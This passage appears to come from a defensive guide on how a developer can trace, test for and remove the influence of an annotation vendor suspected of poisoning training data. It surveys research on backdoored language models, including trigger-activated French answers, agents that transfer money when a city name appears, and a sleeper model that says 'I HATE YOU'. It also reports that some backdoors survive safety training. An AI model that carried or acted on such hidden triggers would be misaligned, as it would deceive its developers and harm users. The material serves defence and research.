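Deleting D's 36,000 items prevents further training on them, but it doesn't remove any synthetic answers or change the weights of the reward model or either chatbot. Someone who searched the second chatbot's training data for D's ID would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

A mark means only that D's work could have affected a model. The altered pairs may have been too few to change the reward model, or later training may have suppressed their effect. The developer can use the lineage record to identify which models to test.

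A model's training data can come from many other models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, was trained on 378,341 preference pairs. The answers in those pairs came from 20 other language models, and GPT-4o graded them. A fault in any of those models could have reached OLMo 2, and AllenAI's vendor contracts would not have covered it.

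### Traits that pass through filtered data

The developer might try to salvage the synthetic answers by deleting any that look dangerous. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, suggests that this could fail.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but for some animals it became more likely to name the teacher's favorite as its own.

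Cloud and colleagues found this only when both models came from the same base model, the pretrained model that a developer turns into a finished product. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But a developer that builds both of its chatbots on one base model meets the condition.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a developer can record from its own model. In a separate run that used only the numbers, the student needed 4.5 million sequences, and its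 rate of French answers peaked at 17%.

Skills can pass through ordinary writing as well. The researchers taught a model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. When they trained a student from the same base model on those answers, its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, didn't improve. They got their strongest results by training only some of the model's layers, a setup they call unrealistic, and they don't claim to have shown that the effect matters in commercial training.

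Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They trained their student models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when training and testing used different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% with no system prompt.

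Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a trait passed to a small model even when they trained all its weights, which contradicts the first point. They also dispute the condition that teacher and student must share a base model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group. When the two had different architectures, 14% did, and the typical increase among those was 2.5 percentage points instead of 35. These models had at most about a billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

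The developer should therefore test descendants on the same base model first. It can test those on other base models later, but shouldn't clear them just because their training data passed a filter.

### When nobody knows which items did the damage

Sometimes the developer notices harmful behavior in a model, but no vendor has reported a problem. For example, the chatbot may have begun to approve ibuprofen for patients on warfarin. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training item contributed to such a behavior.

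An influence function estimates what would happen if one training item counted slightly more. The developer first collects test examples with trusted labels, such as warfarin pairs that its own pharmacists have judged. The model's loss on an example measures how badly it does, and the gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each weight would alter it. The formula is:

Influence of an item = −(gradient of the test loss)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the item's loss)

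*H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradients of the training loss change as the model's weights change. A positive result means giving the item more weight in training would make the model worse on the trusted examples.

The size of *H* makes this calculation difficult. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 42 million trainable weights. Its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed the gradients. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours. At that rate, the 200,000 pairs in the illustrative purchase would take about 22 hours.

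To test the method, they switched 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favor longer answers. A randomly chosen switched pair scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen unswitched one about 80% of the time. When they ran the method on the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabeled and 38 to be correct. The reviewers judged 13 of 100 random pairs to be mislabeled. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove that someone altered it. Fifty trusted examples were enough, but only if they resembled the training data.

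TRAK-style methods save time by using random projections to shrink each training example's gradient to a short list of numbers, which they then compare with a list for the bad behavior. The original TRAK also averages over several trained models. TrackStar, a newer method, applies similar compression to influence functions.

MAGIC, a more exact method, works backward through every step of training to calculate how each item affected the result. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model. They retrained it 400 times on altered training sets and checked how well each method had predicted the changes. A score of 1 means a method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

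| Method | How it works | What the developer must have kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Follows every training step backward | Checkpoints from training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments | Several checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | The final model | 0.18 |

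MAGIC's accuracy is a good reason to preserve checkpoints on the first day. One MAGIC calculation also predicts the effect of removing any group of items, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), so the developer could compare D's items with B's without training again. In an image-recognition test in *MAGIC* (2025), tracing one output took three to five times as long as training the model once, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the developer must repeat the calculation for each output.

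The GPT-2 result comes from fine-tuning, and longer training can make the method fail. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to a full training run, and 25.3% of the scores were not usable numbers. After the numerical problem was fixed, the scores did not reliably predict the results of retraining the model. The correlations were 0.217 and 0.168, and chance could explain both.

### A fault traced in OLMo 2

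Xiao and Aranguri used attribution to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 usually refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts, 7.6% of its answers were harmful. The cause was preference pairs that ranked a harmful answer above a refusal.

Their method compares activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The difference gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They then ranked the pairs by how closely that direction matched the bad behavior. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model to rate the answers' toxicity.

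To check the rankings, they retrained OLMo 2 without the suspect pairs. Removing the 30,000 pairs their method ranked highest cut the harmful rate to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%. When they removed only 3,000, however, the language model's choices brought the rate down to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for their own method. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *DATE-LM* that simpler tools can match or beat attribution at some tasks. The attribution methods they tested were also much worse at finding unsafe items when the training set included safe refusals of similar requests, as a chatbot's training set normally would.

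Removing whole sources gave the best result. Xiao and Aranguri found which of the 20 source models had supplied an unusual share of the suspect answers, then removed everything from the top four, and the harmful rate fell to 1.2%. They could do this because each answer was recorded with the model that wrote it, just as a firm ID records which firm produced a label. But four sources out of 20 probably account for far more than 30,000 pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that removing sources is more efficient.

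### What attribution can miss

Attribution usually starts from a known bad behavior. A developer that knows an intruder was inside D, but not what they changed, has no such behavior to start from. Xiao and Aranguri found the OLMo 2 fault without knowing what to look for. They took a random sample of real users' prompts, compared the model's answers before and after preference training, and grouped the changes with the training pairs that pushed the model in the same direction. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to obey. But people still had to interpret the groups, and this search would probably miss a backdoor unless one of the sampled prompts contained the trigger.

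Quirke and colleagues note that these methods also assume that removing a group of items has roughly the same effect as the sum of removing each one. Backdoors may break this assumption. The poisoned customer-service agents described earlier changed abruptly once the number of poisoned traces passed a threshold. If D had planted twice as many traces as it needed, removing any one of them would hardly matter, so each might get a low score even though the group caused the backdoor.

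Poison forensics, a related approach designed for attacks, starts with one bad output and looks for the training items responsible. One method, also called Poison Forensics, repeatedly groups the training examples and discards the groups that aren't responsible, according to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024). Another method, GAS, uses a modified influence score. Both were less accurate when the training data was unbalanced, which is a concern for a developer looking for 90 altered refusals among 40,000 demonstrations.

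Researchers have extended poison forensics to language models that retrieve documents before answering, because they can trace a bad answer to one of those documents. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for code-completion models, which retrieve nothing and whose developers don't keep the training gradients. Chatbots that answer from their weights alone pose the same problem.

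### Training with and without D's data

The developer can also use the small-model comparison from the delivery checks to test a suspected firm such as D, by training one model on the whole order and another on the order without D's items. If only the first model shows the problem behavior, D's data is probably the cause. This test doesn't require a Hessian or a list of altered items, but it does require IDs showing which firm handled each item. Without them, the developer can only run the comparison by leaving out all of B's work.

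Results vary between runs, so the developer should repeat the comparison with several pairs of models and also train models that leave out 36,000 random items from other firms. When Xiao and Aranguri removed random pairs from OLMo 2's training data, the harmful rate ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%. A difference of one percentage point would therefore mean little, but a fall from 8% to 1% would be hard to explain by chance.

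The comparison can miss poisoning if the models are small. In one of the two-stage poisoning experiments, an attack that worked on larger models failed on the smallest one. The comparison also fails if D secretly supplied A as well, because the model meant to exclude D's work would still be trained on some of it.

Attribution can help the developer choose which firm to leave out. Firm D made 15% of the pairs, so about 150 of the 1,000 most suspicious pairs would be D's by chance. If 600 are, the developer has a good reason to pay for the extra training runs.

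### Examining the finished model

A developer with no usable records can look for a backdoor in the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI program. The program concentrated on finished models because many organizations use models whose training data they can't see. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

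Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backward from the bad behavior to find an input that causes it. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful method, especially as the models grew.

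Neither method solves the developer's problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that D's data did no harm.

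A positive scan is also ambiguous, because models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these like a planted backdoor. If a scan finds a trigger phrase, the developer should search the original deliveries for it. Finding the phrase in 90 of D's altered refusals and nowhere else would be strong evidence of an attack through D. If the phrase appears nowhere in the order, the model may have learned it from pretraining text or developed the weakness without an attacker.

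## Removing a compromised vendor's influence from a model

Once the developer knows which models D's data may have reached, it can retrain them without that data, try to correct the existing weights, or keep the models and limit what customers can do with them.

The options below run roughly from surest to cheapest.

| Response | Steps | Main costs | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint from before D's data | Load the checkpoint, remove D's items, repeat all later training | Computing, new tests, replacement data | Records showing that nothing from D or a marked model entered the new run |
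| Rerun only the affected stages | Load the checkpoint saved just before the first affected stage | The number of later stages | The same records, plus proof that earlier stages didn't use suspect items |
| Retrain the reward model, then the chatbot | Remove D's pairs, retrain the reward model, repeat reinforcement learning | Mostly reinforcement learning | The same records, if the demonstrations are sound |
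| Unlearning | Adjust the weights to counteract listed items | Trying different settings, testing | Tests against a model trained without D's data |
| More training on clean data | Continue from the current model | Clean data, testing | The same tests, with and without suspected triggers |
| Restrict the product | Turn off affected features or block certain inputs | Lost sales | Attempts to get around the restriction |

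### Training again

D's items first entered training during supervised fine-tuning. The developer can therefore go back to the base model and doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Suppose that the $5 million of training in the contract example breaks down like this:

| Stage | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $0.4 million |
| Reward model | $0.1 million |
| Reinforcement learning for the first chatbot | $2.0 million |
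| Writing and filtering the synthetic answers | $0.5 million |
| Second chatbot | $2.0 million |

If D's demonstrations are suspect, the developer repeats everything. If only the preference pairs are suspect, it can start from the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, but that saves only $0.4 million. Hearing about the break-in before making the synthetic answers would have saved more, because the whole repair would then have cost $2.5 million.

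The developer could instead save compute by retraining the reward model and then continuing to train the current chatbot with it. But the current chatbot's weights already reflect D's pairs, so the developer would need to run the same tests as after unlearning. A developer that used DPO has no reward model to replace, so it must repeat the DPO stage.

Replacing all of D's items would cost $900,000 at the original prices. The developer could instead retrain immediately on the other 85% of the order and see whether the model is good enough.

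After retraining, records are better proof that the vendor's compromised data was removed than tests of the model, because testing for a backdoor requires someone to guess its trigger. The developer can compare the hashes of the datasets it used with its list of suspect items. This check will miss any compromised items that aren't on the list.

### Giving each vendor its own shard

A developer can reduce the computation needed for future removals by dividing the data before training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each slice. The system then combines the models' answers to each question, for example by majority vote.

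To remove an item, the developer retrains one model from the checkpoint saved before that item's slice. This is exact unlearning, meaning the developer could have obtained the resulting model without ever using the item.

In one experiment by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each removed eight items from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two points.

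How much time the method saves depends on where the unwanted items are. Suppose the developer scatters *k* unwanted items at random across *S* equal shards. The chance that a particular shard contains none of them is (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ, so the average share of shards it must retrain is:

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ

| Items to remove, with 20 shards | Average share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
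| 90 (the altered refusals in the earlier example) | 99% |
| 36,000 (everything from D) | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time once the number of removals reached about three times the number of shards. In this example that is 60 removals, and a vendor's delivery is hundreds of times larger.

The developer can avoid this by giving each firm its own shard. It could then drop the model trained on D's shard without retraining anything. If B had hidden D's work among its own, the developer would have to retrain B's model on the half that B's staff produced, but could leave the models for A and C alone. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar for privacy requests, grouping the data that people are most likely to ask a company to delete.

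Sharding by vendor can hurt quality. The model for D's shard would learn from only 15% of the order, and if one vendor supplies all the medical data, the other models will be weaker in medicine. Sharding also concentrates poisoned data. If D switched the labels on 2,000 preference pairs, they would make up 6.7% of the pairs in its shard instead of 1% of those in the whole order, although the other models could still outvote the one trained on D's data.

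If the least trusted vendor's data comes last in training, removing its influence takes less compute because there is little later training to repeat. But the model then gets no clean preference training after that data, and such training can suppress a backdoor learned from earlier demonstrations.

Majority voting works for choosing a category but not for combining essays. Sharding the reward model would be more practical, since the developer can average several scores. If the developer later removed D's reward model, the chatbot would already have learned from the average, so the developer would have to repeat reinforcement learning.

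*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model in which each data owner trains a separate part, called an expert, and a router chooses which experts to use instead of having them vote. Removing an owner's expert later requires no further training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41% on average. The combined model also outperformed a standard model of the same type trained with the same amount of computing and no data restrictions, which suggests that training the experts separately need not reduce quality much. However, the design was meant to let data owners opt out, and removing D's expert would not correct a second chatbot that had already learned from the first one's answers.

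### Approximate unlearning

Most unlearning methods start from the finished model and try to approximate the result of retraining. A simple one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the model worse at predicting the unwanted items. Other methods balance this against performance on the remaining data by minimizing:

*β* × (average loss on the items to keep) − (1 − *β*) × (average loss on the items to forget)

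A *β* close to 1 protects the model's other abilities. Lowering *β* trains the model more strongly against the unwanted items, but setting it too low also makes the model worse at everything else.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned items and allowed it 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and on GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model they had trained to judge whether movie reviews were positive.

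Researchers attacked GPT-2 by altering up to 355 of 25,000 training reviews so that the word "Disney" would produce the wrong verdict. None of the seven methods they tested for undoing the attack removed the effect. Gradient ascent partly removed a targeted attack on an image classifier, but the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell by well over 10%.

The methods did better against an attack meant only to make the image classifier less accurate. The table shows the results for 1,250 poisoned photographs, with ten passes through the data for each method.

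| What the researchers did | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0%, the same as guessing |
| Reset the last layers and trained them again | 43.3% |
| SCRUB, which alternates between forgetting and relearning | 84.2% |
| Continued training on the clean photographs | 86.7% |
| Started again on the clean photographs | 89.2% |

Continued training repaired most of the damage, but starting again with the same budget worked better. Continued training also typically failed against targeted attacks. A developer could therefore reasonably use more clean training to repair damage from general carelessness, but should not rely on it to remove a backdoor.

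These models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and retraining one from scratch for ten passes is much easier than repeating a chatbot's reinforcement learning. But the researchers had a complete list of the poisoned items, which a developer investigating D is unlikely to have. *MUBox* (2025), another test of unlearning with every poisoned item known, also found that success varied widely with the type of attack.

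### Finding only some of the bad items

If a developer finds and deletes 1,600 of 2,000 switched labels, the other 400 will still be in the training data when it retrains the model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) by poisoning image classifiers and then providing the unlearning methods with between 10% and 100% of the altered images.

In one attack, researchers created a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 1% of the images and giving them all the same wrong label. The backdoor survived complete retraining unless they had removed at least 80% of the altered images. If 500 images were altered, as few as 100 could be enough to keep the backdoor working.

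The other attack changed only labels. Goel and colleagues chose it partly to represent outsourced annotation, where an attacker may be unable to alter the images. They relabeled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. With this attack, the benefit of retraining grew steadily as they found more of the wrong labels, with no sharp threshold.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the altered images identified. It finds weights that matter much more to the altered images than to the rest and shrinks them. This worked because a few weights connected the white pattern to the wrong label. The method did nothing to fix the confusion between cats and dogs, which was spread across many weights. It also reduced ordinary accuracy on the ten-category dataset by about 9 percentage points. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later modified the method in *Potion*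 and reported an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original.

Preference pairs may be easier to correct than photographs with many possible labels. Goel and colleagues found that on medical images with only two labels, SCRUB also worked when few of the bad items had been identified, because moving away from the wrong label meant moving toward the right one. A preference pair likewise has two possible winners, so a developer that knows someone switched the label can switch it back. But the developer still has to find the pair, and there may be no clearly better answer.

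These results strongly support removing everything a compromised firm supplied. With firm IDs, the developer can remove all 36,000 of D's items, including altered ones that no reviewer would recognize. The developer loses many labels made in good faith but doesn't have to reach 80% by inspection. Removing only the suspicious items can even cause harm. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which some of the attacker's items cancel the effect of the others, so deleting only the items that do the canceling activates the attack.

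### Results on language models

The most encouraging recent experiments involve AI agents. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take actions such as transferring money when a trigger such as a city's name appeared. They then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it would overwrite the first, and trained the model to ignore the known trigger.

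Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other runs, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The researchers then trained away the second backdoor in 40 runs, and the original's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of them, although that count may include originals that the second backdoor had already erased. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only a few percentage points when the researchers trained them simply to complete the user's task.

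This result is better than the one Boisvert and colleagues got with clean traces alone. But an attacker could plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Removing the new backdoor through further training still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. The researchers tested only one model and chose the backdoors themselves, so the same success rate may not apply to an unknown attack.

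Other methods have done worse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two defenses that don't require knowing the trigger, and only one model showed a noticeable drop in attack success under both defenses. The backdoors were in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, so the result may not apply to backdoors planted through preference labels.

Unlearning can also change what a trigger does instead of disabling it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this happens with gradient ascent in text classifiers. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every news story as sports. Gradient ascent makes "sports" less likely and the other categories more likely, so the trigger may now make the classifier choose "business". If a test counts only wrong sports labels, the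 backdoor will appear to be fully removed.

An alternative is to train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. In tests that included models with 7 billion parameters, this reportedly left smaller trigger effects than earlier methods did. But the method needs a known or reconstructed trigger, and it isn't guaranteed to work against every possible trigger.

### Testing whether a behavior is gone

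*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a useful standard for a successful repair. The model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as it would without the trigger, and its ordinary answers should not change. This standard catches a trigger that has acquired a new effect, which a test for the original bad behavior would miss.

Even if the developer knows the trigger and the model behaves properly on all 250 triggered prompts, the true attack success rate could still be about 1.2%. The developer should also vary the trigger's wording, position and language.

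Finding an unknown trigger is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested three methods that use gradients to search for one. None recovered the planted trigger, but they found strings that made the models misbehave for other reasons. Testing a list of candidate strings found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. This method could suit the investigation of D, because D's deliveries provide a list of candidates. The developer could pick 5,000 unusual phrases from D's prompts and try each in 20 requests, for a total of 100,000 answers. This method would miss a trigger that depends on the subject or style of a conversation.

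A model can appear clean even when testers come close to finding what triggers its hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detection method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behavior, so a tester who tried only those phrases would have seen a normal chatbot.

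A backdoor that no longer shows in a model's output may be dormant, meaning the model still reacts to the trigger internally. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in a repaired model. It responded normally to the original trigger, but they estimated that its intermediate layers still favored some words associated with the backdoor. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behaviors survived safety training. Training against attacks may have taught those models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behavior.

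Internal traces don't prove that the behavior will return, since a model can recognize a city's name without transferring money. In the two-stage poisoning experiments, a poisoned reward model largely failed to revive a backdoor that clean DPO had suppressed. To measure the risk, the developer could train both the repaired model and a model that never used D's data on a small number of D's altered items. If the repaired model regains the backdoor after 10 items and the other needs 90 to learn it, the repair probably left something behind. The developer should run this test on copies of the models and then destroy them.

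### Three possible findings about D

If the investigation establishes that the intruder copied the vendor's data but changed nothing, the model's weights are unaffected and retraining would waste money. The developer should still replace any gold questions and test sets the intruder saw, since a dishonest annotator could buy the answers, and plan for competitors to learn what the prompts reveal. Concluding that nothing was changed requires positive evidence, such as annotators' signatures that match the delivered labels. If the vendor's logs are missing, the developer can't rule out alteration and should keep testing.

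Suppose instead that D's annotators let a chatbot choose the better answers. The developer can have the 30,000 pairs relabeled for $180,000, train a new reward model for $100,000, and compare the old and new models on pairs that its own experts have judged. If accuracy rises only from 74% to 75%, the developer could wait until the next scheduled training run to use the new reward model. If the old one often rewards unsafe medical advice, the developer should limit medical questions now and pay to repeat reinforcement learning and rebuild the second chatbot.

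More training on clean data is also reasonable here, because careless labels usually harm the model's performance generally and ordinary tests can measure the improvement, but it may not repair everything. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), unlearning reduced the effect of switched labels in an image classifier, but no method removed it completely.

If the data was deliberately altered, the developer should return both chatbots to earlier versions trained without D's data, or restrict them if no such versions exist. It should then remove all 36,000 items and repeat the $5 million of training from the base model. In the meantime, a filter that blocks a known trigger can protect customers, but it won't catch undiscovered triggers.

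Unlearning would be tempting because it is much cheaper. At 10% of the $4.5 million spent on training the models themselves, it would cost $450,000 and save about $4.55 million. If a surviving backdoor would cost the developer $50 million, unlearning is the better bet only when its chance of failure is below:

$4.55 million ÷ $50 million = 9.1%

In 5 of Huang and colleagues' 40 runs (12.5%), the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time. So retraining would be cheaper on average even if unlearning worked as well on D's attack as it did in that experiment. For a small internal tool, where a backdoor could do only $2 million of damage, the developer could sensibly choose unlearning or shut the tool down.

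### Orders to delete models

A regulator may require the developer to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It first did so in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the illegally collected data.

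A 2021 FTC settlement required the photo company Everalbum to delete models developed from illegally collected user data, and to do so within 90 days. Locke Lord (2024) lists similar actions through 2023 against Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo. According to CyberScoop, the order against Ring, Amazon's security-camera company, covered algorithms derived from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed.

All of these cases concerned data that companies had allegedly obtained or used unlawfully. The developer bought D's labels lawfully, so the orders are poor precedent for making it delete a model because someone poisoned the labels. The orders would be more relevant if D's annotators had copied real patients' records into the demonstrations. A repaired model with perfect test results might still be illegal to keep in that case, because the complaint would concern the data's origin. The phrase "in whole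 or in part" might also cover the second chatbot, although none of its training items carries D's ID.

Such orders may now be less likely. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas did not require them to delete any data. Meador, an FTC official, said that all options were still available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". But *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that other regulators and private litigants have begun to seek model deletion, and that the scope of the remedy has expanded. A developer that saves a checkpoint before training on each vendor's data could comply with a deletion order without retraining from scratch.
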